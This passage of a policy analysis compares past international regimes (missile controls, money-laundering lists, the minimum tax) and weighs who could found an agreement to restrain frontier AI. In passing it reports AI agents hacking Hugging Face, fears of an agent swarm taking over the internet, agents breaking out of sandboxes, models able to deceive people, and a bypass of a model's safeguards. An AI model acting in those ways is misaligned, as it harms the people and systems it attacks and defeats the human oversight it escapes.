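| What members gave up | Some missile exports | Some bank secrecy, and the cost of checking customers | The freedom to attract large companies with very low taxes | Almost nothing |
| How they moved outsiders | Refused to sell them parts; the United States also used sanctions | Published lists of countries with weak controls | Taxed profits that other countries had undertaxed | Offered advice and help with finance |
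| Who joined | 35 countries, but not China | 40 members, including China; about 200 countries and territories accept the standards | 137 countries and territories agreed, but fewer passed laws | More than 40 countries, but not China or India |
| What resulted | Some programmes slowed or ended, others did not | Many new laws, with less evidence of reduced crime | A working tax with an exemption for American companies | Shared technical work, with no measured cut in emissions |

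The Climate Club is the least demanding. Its members compare policies, work on common definitions of low-carbon steel and cement, and help poorer countries find money for cleaner factories. They have no common carbon price and no penalty for outsiders, so a country has little reason to refuse membership or to change its policies after joining.

### Refusing to sell missiles

The missile regime restricts exports and leaves its members free to build missiles for themselves. Under its guidelines, members should almost always refuse to export a missile that can carry 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 km. Each government applies the guidelines through its own laws, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The founders gave up little, because they seldom sold such missiles outside their alliances.

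Their clearest success was probably the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing with help from European companies. Western governments tightened their controls, the United States pressed Argentina and Egypt to stop, and the project ended in the early 1990s. Argentina joined the regime in 1993. But Argentina's government was also short of money and wanted better relations with Washington, so the controls may not have been decisive.

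Missile controls can delay the wrong programme, as they did in India. In 1993 Russia, under American pressure, backed out of a promise to teach India how to make a powerful rocket engine for launching satellites. India did not fly its own version successfully until 2014. Its main nuclear missiles, however, burn a different kind of fuel from that engine. North Korea, which never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold missile technology to Iran and Pakistan and tested its own intercontinental missiles in 2017.

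China has followed some of the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules without becoming a member. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for helping Pakistan's missile programme. It lifted them in 1992 after China promised to follow the regime's guidelines, then imposed new sanctions in 1993 over further transfers. In 1994 China made a more specific promise to stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles above the regime's limits, and in 2002 it published its own list of controlled missile goods. It applied to join in 2004, but the members have not admitted it, partly because they doubt its enforcement.

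China largely stopped selling complete missiles of this size, though the United States has continued to penalise Chinese companies for selling parts. A G7 agreement can therefore influence an excluded rival, but in this case American sanctions and the offer to lift them were much of the reason China changed its behaviour. China was also giving up only sales to other countries and never had to limit its own missiles.

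Competition later weakened the founders' restraint. The regime treats large drones as missiles, so the United States refused to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern countries, and China sold them instead. In 2020 the US government announced it would no longer apply the regime's strictest rule to slower drones.

### Publishing a list of countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as legal income. The G7 created it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries, and the FATF issued its first forty recommendations the next year. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official cites it as an example of how fast governments can create an institution when they concentrate on a problem.

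The task force gained much more influence when it began naming countries it judged uncooperative. In June 2000 it listed 15 countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Bahamas. It eventually named 23, and by October 2006 it had removed them all after they changed their laws or practices. Russia left the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003, though the other members suspended it in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine.

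The list works mainly through private banks. A bank that handles money from a listed country has to run extra checks and risks a large fine if it misses a crime, so it may charge more or refuse the business. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being on the task force's milder "grey list" reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of national income. The estimate is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors.

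Publishing a list avoids much of the free-riding among enforcers that weakens trade penalties, because governments don't have to agree on tariffs or persuade their own consumers to pay them. But Iran and North Korea have stayed on the harsher list for years because sanctions had already cut them off from most foreign banks.

The task force's own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had adequate laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were much less successful at using them. The founders don't always meet the standards either. The task force has never put the United States on a list, although American states long let people set up companies without revealing who owned them, and in 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their owners.

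A similar list for AI could name countries that host unsafe developers, and cloud companies and insurers might then avoid those countries. The list would probably work best against small countries that depend on foreign investment.

### Taxing what other countries leave untaxed

In June 2021 the G7's finance ministers agreed that large companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they earn them. By November, 137 countries and territories had accepted a version of the plan. The aim was to stop countries from competing for companies by cutting their tax rates, because that competition leaves all of them with less revenue.

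Suppose a company earns 100 in a low-tax country, which charges it 5. The low-tax country can collect another 10 to reach the 15% floor. If it doesn't, the company's home country can. If neither does, the other countries where the company has staff and equipment can divide the 10 among themselves under the undertaxed profits rule. This example leaves out an exemption for some profits linked to wages and equipment.

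The company pays 15 in every case. The low-tax country saves the company nothing by staying out, and gives up 10 in revenue. Countries no longer gain from free-riding, and those that enforce the rule make money from it, whereas a tariff usually costs the country that imposes it. In 2024 the OECD estimated that the tax would raise $155–192 billion a year worldwide.

The United States helped lead the negotiations under President Biden, but Congress never passed the necessary law. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered higher taxes on investors from countries that used the undertaxed profits rule against American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt those companies from the parts of the system that let one country tax profits earned in another, and Congress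 dropped the proposal. The wider group of more than 140 countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

In the example, if the company is American, only the low-tax country can now collect the missing 10. But if it does, the company may move its profits to another country that doesn't. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it applies to a company's foreign profits taken together, so high taxes in one country can offset very low taxes in another.

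The minimum tax agreement survived the United States' withdrawal because each remaining country can collect revenue without American help. The EU, Britain, Japan and others still apply the tax to their own companies, and a country can still tax American companies' local profits up to the 15% floor, so IPS Journal goes too far in saying that the effort "unravelled". But the American exemption puts the remaining countries' companies at a disadvantage against American competitors, which gives those companies a reason to lobby for an exemption of their own.

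An AI agreement would lose more of its value without the United States than a tax agreement would. European governments can tax European companies whatever the United States does, but a limit on frontier AI that exempted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave the most advanced work in the G7 unrestrained.

### The Hiroshima process

The G7's work on frontier AI began with a voluntary code of conduct, which resembles the Climate Club more than the tax. Companies that ignore the code face no penalty. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their 2023 summit in Japan, and that October they published the code, which lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. Developers should test their systems for serious risks before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do safely, and protect them from theft.

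A reporting system followed in February 2025. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round. A revised version had answers from 31 organisations by 2 October 2026, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Seven participants were Japanese in both rounds, so the increase came entirely from other countries.

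These numbers show that developers use the system, but not that it makes them more careful. Companies write the answers themselves, and may describe precautions they would have taken anyway. But because the answers are public, researchers and customers can compare developers, and a company may be embarrassed to abandon a precaution it has described.

The wider group of supporters, called the Friends Group, has grown faster. Japan started it in May 2024, and by August 2026 it had 69 countries and the EU, about ten times the membership of the G7. A country can support the process without passing a law or hosting a developer that reports. Akinai similarly argues that Japan's plan to enlarge the group would not by itself produce more reports.

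G7 leaders gave frontier AI safety little attention at their 2025 summit in Canada. Their main statement on AI was about prosperity, and the projects they announced were meant to speed up AI adoption by governments and small businesses, as Shamir and Khullar describe. Digital ministers returned to security in May 2026 and stressed guarding AI systems against misuse, according to the British government's summary, *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026). They also praised the revised reporting system and supported a larger Friends Group.

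### The Évian summit

Access to American AI had become an urgent problem for G7 leaders by the time they met in Évian, France, on 15 June 2026. Three days earlier, the US government had issued the order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials acted after a researcher at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

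The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) addresses frontier AI in one paragraph. The leaders asked their finance ministers and central banks to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with regulators and companies. They also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. The statement, which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported, sets no limit on AI development and no deadline for action.

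Leaders privately discussed letting a few "trusted partners" use the restricted American models, according to three unnamed diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. One source said delegates had raised the idea mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, around the opening dinner. Another said the partners could be countries or companies. The partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The leaders' statement did not mention the idea.

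President Macron did speak publicly about access. Japan Today reported that he expected progress within weeks and argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington might shut it off at any moment. That gives the United States a commercial reason to offer reliable access, although it had just put security first.

The US government then settled the matter without a G7 scheme. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, but these were only American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. Four days later, the government lifted the restrictions on both models after Anthropic added safeguards. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company was also working with the government to give more of its partners access to Mythos 5, both in the US and abroad.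 The other six governments got much of what they wanted, but it depended on a decision that the US government could reverse.

### The executives' call for a US-led coalition

On the last day of the summit, the leaders had a closed lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Two people who spoke anonymously to the American broadcaster CNBC said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called there for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* repeats this account. One of those two people and a third unnamed person said that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead. According to only one source, Amodei wanted the coalition to cooperate on access to models and on a chip trade that excludes China.

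OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, openly proposed an international forum that would set standards for testing AI and provide expert analysis of its risks. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said that leaders from other countries had accepted that the United States could take the lead on standards. Lehane spoke on the record, but he represents a company that would benefit from American leadership.

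The lunch produced no binding commitments. The coalition these executives described would also help their companies in some ways, since one set of standards is cheaper to meet than seven and denying chips to China would hold back competitors. As reported, neither proposal included a limit on how capable a model its members could build.

France's guest list included developers from every G7 country and from India. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, sees this as a sign that the other G7 members want to depend less on the United States. They are trying to cooperate with Washington while building alternatives to American AI.

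### From Évian to the Paris call

Alarm about AI grew during the summer, especially after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September Carney suggested an international AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 colleagues on 22 September. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that this "technology stability board" would test models before release, but nobody had yet created or formally announced it.

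The Financial Stability Board is a good precedent for the G7. The G7 founded its predecessor, the small Financial Stability Forum, in 1999, and ten years later the G20, which includes China, enlarged the forum into the present board. The board's recommendations are not binding, but governments have used many of them in their own financial rules.

G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss the security of frontier AI. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that they agreed to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods for assessing risks. France, as chair, then published a statement that covered loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, and discussed steps developers could take before a release. The statement also mentioned a high-level group to connect the G7's digital, cyber, financial and diplomatic work.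 Akinai stresses that the group was only an option, and that the ministers preferred to build on existing work, including the Hiroshima reports, rather than create a new institution.

Fewer governments were ready to sign something more specific. On 9 November, France and Canada joined Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in a declaration on AI safety, the "Paris call". The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, and supported independent testing supervised by national authorities.

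Ten companies signed too, including at least one from each G7 country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the US government did not, and British, German, Italian and Japanese developers also signed without their governments. Google, Meta and xAI were not among the first signatories, but the declaration remains open to new ones. The Dutch signature is useful because the Netherlands makes lithography machines, but the six governments host few of the companies whose models they want to evaluate. Nine days later, Carney still called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

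### Strengths and weaknesses as a founder

The G7's main asset is its market. Together with the rest of the EU, its members produce about half of the world's income, so a small country could lose a great deal if they restricted trade with it. In the simulated climate clubs, the United States and the EU were effective founders because of their large markets.

Its members also trust each other more than the members of most other possible founding groups do. Six belong to NATO, and Japan has its own defence treaty with the United States. An inspection reveals secrets, but the operator of an American data centre has less to fear from British or Japanese inspectors than from Chinese ones. G7 countries could therefore test inspection methods on each other and offer the ones that work to other countries. These methods would not reassure China about American compliance unless Chinese experts could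 check them.

That trust has declined. Canada broke off trade talks with the United States in August 2026, and the June order showed the other members that Washington could cut off their access to AI without warning. They have little to threaten in return. If they jointly refused to buy American AI, they would hurt American developers but also leave their own companies with weaker tools. Japan and Germany supply important materials and optics for making chips, but withholding these would damage an industry they also depend on.

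The other six could go ahead without the United States, as France and Canada did with the Paris call, but their limits would then apply mainly to developers behind the frontier. If the United States joins, the agreement has to suit President Trump, who has refused to slow down. The tax exemption suggests that the others would rather weaken an agreement than fight Washington over it. The United States will also chair the G7 in 2027 and set its agenda.

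China's absence causes a different problem. If the United States did accept limits within the G7, its developers would stop while China's continued, and in Gan's main case China would catch up in about 12 months. The missile regime offers a partial answer, because China agreed to follow some of its rules without joining, in return for an end to sanctions. A G7 agreement could similarly offer to lift chip controls if China accepted matching limits and inspections. But China would have to stop developing a technology it considers vital, a much larger concession than giving up some missile sales. Bitter adds that excluding China leaves open whether the G7 can claim that its framework represents the world.

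### Access and standards are not limits

The G7 has made most progress where its members' interests conflict least. If each country required its own safety test, a developer would have to pass seven, but only one if the countries accepted each other's results. Developers would then save money, and no government would gain much by leaving. Accepting each other's results resembles a stag hunt, in which each country does best by cooperating if the others do, and here a country would lose little by misjudging the others. A limit on development may be a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country gains by defecting whatever the others do.

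Access to powerful AI tools is a club benefit that the United States could offer as a reward for accepting limits. The scheme that leaders discussed in Évian would have admitted countries or companies that Washington trusted with these tools, whether or not they restrained their own AI. Wider access would also bring American developers more customers and more money to build the next model. And access gives the United States no reason to limit itself, because it already has the models.

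Common standards are still useful preparation. The missile regime needed an agreed range and weight, and the minimum tax needed an agreed rate. An AI limit needs a similar threshold, based on either computing power, as in MIRI's proposal, or what a model can do in a test. Neither the leaders' statement in June nor the chair's statement in October proposed a threshold, but shared evaluation methods would make it easier to choose one and check who exceeds it.

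Canada's proposed board could come closer to a limit if governments banned the release of any model that failed its tests. Even then, a developer could keep training more capable models and using them internally. Solomon was worried about agents that "break out of a sandbox", the closed environment in which a developer runs them. An agent can do that before any test for public release, so preventing it would require rules on how companies train and use models internally.

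## Who should found an AI agreement

An agreement to restrain frontier AI could begin with the G7, an existing group of allied democracies. It could also begin with the United States and China, or with middle powers, which have economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI developer. Any founders must be able to restrain themselves and keep outsiders from overtaking them, and the powers still outside the agreement must have a reason to join.

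Founders are harder to overtake if they hold most of the world's computing capacity. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the American share at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else.

| Founding coalition | Founders' share | Largest outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States and EU | 80% | China, 15% |
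| United States and China | 90% | EU, 5% |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 10% | United States, 75% |

### Allied democracies first

The best-known case for beginning with democracies is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive. Its premise is that AI is advancing faster than efforts to make it safe. Amodei says progress has sped up drastically since about the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

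His next premise is that extra time would now be useful. In 2023, he argues, models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had little to study. Today's models can do both, and he believes one or two more years of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

The remaining premises concern China. Amodei doubts that Beijing would slow down too, so he wants to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would protect the lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, guarding against model theft and stopping unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers). In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic adds that the leading countries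 can shape the rules for everyone.

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has committed to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

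Amodei does not propose that democracies stop training models, and he considers a global pause unlikely. Whether democracies slow down or stop affects whether China would overtake them. In Gan's main case, a leader can slow to a fifth of its former speed and stay in front. If blocking distillation halved the rate at which China learns from American work, China would need about 16 months to catch up after a halt, rather than 12. A coalition without China could therefore do roughly what Amodei asks, if Chinese developers depend on American work as heavily as Gan assumes.

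This coalition's harder task is to restrain itself. Amodei can bind only his own company, and rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so his plan includes an antitrust waiver. The American government could act without waiting for an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that, with almost no preparation, the government could already require American companies to pace their work. But President Trump rejected a slowdown. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that Amodei's follow-up essay turned to legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

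### Whether a bloc against China could admit China

Amodei had already called for an alliance of democracies in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says that alliance would use supply chains and export controls to separate itself from autocracies. A coalition that forms to outcompete China may struggle to become one that restrains both sides, because its members would have joined to stay ahead and its companies would have grown used to markets without Chinese competitors.

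China would also have reason to suspect the offer. If it joined while far behind, equal limits on further development would keep it behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how Beijing would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why Americans should expect to control a technology powerful enough to provide it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the September essay an attempt to "exclude China" from global AI governance.

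Hostile language about China may make an agreement harder to reach. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He cites research showing that hostile descriptions of an adversary make people less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but concedes that the research was on the public, not political leaders.

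The New Indian Express makes a related criticism using the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a laggard may race because its rival has paused. The newspaper argues that such a laggard stops racing when it comes to fear catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips doesn't increase that fear. Yet Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing. Although chip controls can't persuade China that the danger is real, they may still help by making overtaking look hopeless, because in the same model the temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level.

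There is one close precedent, CoCom, a committee the United States and its allies ran during the Cold War to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. It never admitted the Soviet Union. The allies closed it in 1994, and Russia helped found its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, two years later. The Financial Action Task Force admitted both Russia and China, but its founders did not create it to keep either country behind.

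An early public offer to lift the chip controls in return for limits would make the change easier. Under Amodei's plan, the democracies would settle their own limits before China agrees to any, so China would have to trust that the offer would still stand when it was ready to accept.

### The United States and China first

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI avoids this problem by making China a founder. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and other countries with power over AI development could join the council later. Each founder would use its own intelligence gathering to verify the other's compliance, because neither would trust the other's declarations about its chips.

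Members would accept the caps on training runs and the monitoring of chips described earlier, and would restrict research into better training methods. The halt would last until researchers had a several-year record of solving safety problems and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse and concentrated power, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would give up America's lead and some of the benefits of AI.

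Countries that join would get security as well as access to computing. Those that refuse would face chip export controls, then diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If an outsider still worked towards superintelligence, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt that work.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*, also begins with the United States and China, but aims for a slower advance. In the scenario, the two governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Computing capacity continues to grow, but the agreement deliberately slows improvements in AI training methods. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

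Plan A would make research ideas public so that everyone could scrutinise them. One critic fears that researchers might then publish a method efficient enough to build dangerous AI on modest hardware. Confining research to cleared scientists in both countries would keep such a method from everyone else, but either government could still use it in secret. An agreement would then survive only if both governments feared the AI too much to build it even if they could do so undetected.

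The United States and China could do more than any other pair of countries to restrain AI, because they hold about 90% of computing capacity. But Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither country was worried enough to halt AI development. The researchers expect nearly every other country to follow once these two agree, which is plausible for countries that depend on them for trade or protection. Others may resent terms written by two powers, as India resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

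### How much depends on controlling chips

A single reckless project outside an agreement might undo the caution of everyone in it. Scher and colleagues agree that outsiders can't be left alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. They argue that two powers that feared superintelligence enough could bring the other potential developers into the agreement or hold them back, but this depends on keeping chips from outsiders.

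Countries outside the founding group already hold about 10% of the world's computing capacity by The Korea Times' figures, or two thirds as much as China. No single one of them has nearly that much, and American companies probably own some of the total, but a few countries could pool what they have. Scher and colleagues therefore want to locate existing chips as well as track new ones.

To control the supply of new chips, the founders would need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea from the start. The United States could obtain much of that cooperation through its export laws and alliances. If China later left the agreement, its own chip factories would become a risk, because the remaining members could no longer cut off its supply.

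The largest weakness is that developers need fewer chips as their methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. Their draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Suppose someone runs these at 40% of their peak speed to match a model that today takes 10²⁴ calculations, the agreement's limit, to train.

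| Years of further research | Calculations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2 months |

After three years, a cluster too small to monitor could do in two months what once took five years. A single discovery can also eliminate much of this time. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

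Chip control therefore works only together with limits on research, which are harder to verify. If the limits halved the pace of improvement, the figures for year three would arrive in year six. Scher and colleagues note that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could keep track of many of them. But researchers in countries outside the agreement would have no duty to answer an inspector's questions.

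Enforcement could also divide the founders. They might agree to stop a project in a country that neither values, but they might disagree if the country were an American ally or a Chinese partner. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

### Middle powers first

Middle powers could restrain themselves most easily, since few of them have a frontier programme to give up. Their difficulty would be getting the countries that do have one to join. The nearest precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries adopted in 2017. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined.

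One response is to acquire the technology. A blueprint by Oxford researchers for multinational AI development proposes that middle powers pool their resources to build advanced AI. The Korea Times also favours pooling, because many middle powers want a say in AI standards but lack the computing capacity to build a rival frontier model. The June order against Anthropic's models made their dependence on American companies plain. A shared developer could reduce that dependence and give them something to bargain with.

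But a joint project would not restrain anyone, and it could add a competitor to the race. Using the earlier figure of a 20% chance of disaster per project, the risk is 36% with two projects and 49% with three. The joint project would help only if it replaced national ones, or if its founders bound it to limits and then pressed others to accept them. The founders would also struggle to reach the frontier with 10% of the world's computing capacity between them.

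Researchers linked to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, propose that middle powers form a coalition to renounce superintelligence and use their combined economic weight to deter others from building it. The coalition would become more persuasive as it grew, as do other coalitions in which each member adds a penalty for staying outside.

Some middle powers have leverage. The Netherlands could stop selling and servicing its lithography machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Gulf and South-East Asian countries could refuse sites and electricity for data centres. The EU could close a large market to developers that ignore its limits.

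These threats would take time to work, because chips already installed keep running for years. The targets could also retaliate. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, and South Korea relies on American troops. The shipping dispute showed how effectively Washington can threaten governments one at a time. A middle power would take a serious risk by cutting off the United States over AI, and few could withstand the consequences of cutting off both the United States and China.

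They may have more influence as brokers. In 1958, Ireland proposed at the United Nations that countries without nuclear weapons should not acquire them. The General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961, and the United States and the Soviet Union later wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland succeeded because both superpowers wanted to keep the weapons from others and because it asked neither of them to disarm.

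Middle powers could prepare AI limits in a similar way. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. The six governments behind the Paris call have promised a common evaluation framework and could develop one that Washington and Beijing might use later. They could also train inspectors from countries that neither rival regards as an enemy.

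### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. In November 2024 they said that AI should not make decisions about using nuclear weapons. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel to help defuse serious AI incidents and a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. CBS News reported that China's Foreign Ministry also announced a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents, in a one-page statement with few details.

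According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose. Trump told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" to China because the United States was so far ahead, but inspections would require that kind of openness.

Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent listed more practical aims for the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. They were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and create a direct line for serious incidents.

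Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

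Even if Trump and Xi's agreement were put in writing, it would restrict only how armies use AI, not how AI is developed. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that America must stay ahead. The agreement would also be almost impossible to verify, since nobody outside an army can see whether an officer really considered a machine's recommendation. It may hold anyway, because neither government wants its own weapons to start a war by mistake.

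Trump's remarks on regulation were mixed. After the summit, he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the price of "trillions of dollars of value". Yet he had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days before the two presidents met, Washington had tightened its controls on rented chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

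Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying limits. Neither government would have to slow down to begin this work, and it would show whether they could agree on what to count.

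### China's cooperation organisation

China has its own candidate for a founding institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in 2025 as a body that would set rules and make AI a public good for all countries, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. In 2026 Xi also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform among the BRICS, a group of emerging economies.

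This could attract many developing countries, because it offers access without requiring them to give anything up. For the same reason, it gives nobody much incentive to accept limits. An outsider can download an open model as easily as a member can, and no member can recall it if it proves dangerous. The United States is unlikely to join a body that China designed and would host. China and the democracies face the same problem, since each side wants the other to join an organisation built around its own leadership.

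A cooperation body might still become useful if it took on inspections or common tests. The proposal at least shows that the Chinese government accepts international rules on AI in principle, although Xi stressed cooperation and fair access more than restraint when he described it publicly.

### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House argues that governments are unlikely to accept a binding agreement on AI before a crisis. The history of nuclear agreements gives this some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear suppliers formed their group after India's nuclear test, and closed the largest gap in its rules after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

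Governments have sometimes restricted weapons without waiting for a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and the Biological Weapons Convention was not a response to a biological attack. But countries saw little military use for either kind of weapon, whereas many governments see frontier AI as vital.

A crisis may not make restraint more attractive. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed the public and the industry, yet Trump still refused to slow down. Bessent blamed AI-based attacks on Chinese models and concluded that the best defence was for American developers to stay at the frontier. A worse attack could strengthen that argument, especially if each country blamed the other.

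A crisis might also come too late. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as prevent new ones. Chips would also have spread further by then, and secret facilities might exist. If the crisis were a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody would be left to negotiate an agreement.

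Even if Chatham House is right about the politics, governments can prepare an agreement before they are willing to sign it. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and having stricter measures ready for when leaders want them. Governments could also sign early but let the limits take effect only when a model passes an agreed danger threshold. They would then have to agree on the test and trust each other to report the result.

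Without preparation, a leading country that is willing to halt could lose its lead by the time inspections begin. In Gan's main case, if the United States halted immediately after a crisis and inspectors needed a year to organise, China could catch up just as the first inspections began.

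## Why agreements weaken or end

A country that gained by joining an agreement may stop gaining years later. It may come to resent limits that are stricter for it than for others. Rivals may compete in areas the agreement doesn't cover. A country outside the agreement may become more threatening, or new technology may change what the limits allow.

These causes are separate from the legal form of an ending. A country can lawfully withdraw, as the United States did in 2002 when it left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences after giving six months' notice. An agreement expires when its term runs out and nobody renews it. A country commits a breach if it violates an agreement while still bound by it, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. A serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend or end the agreement.

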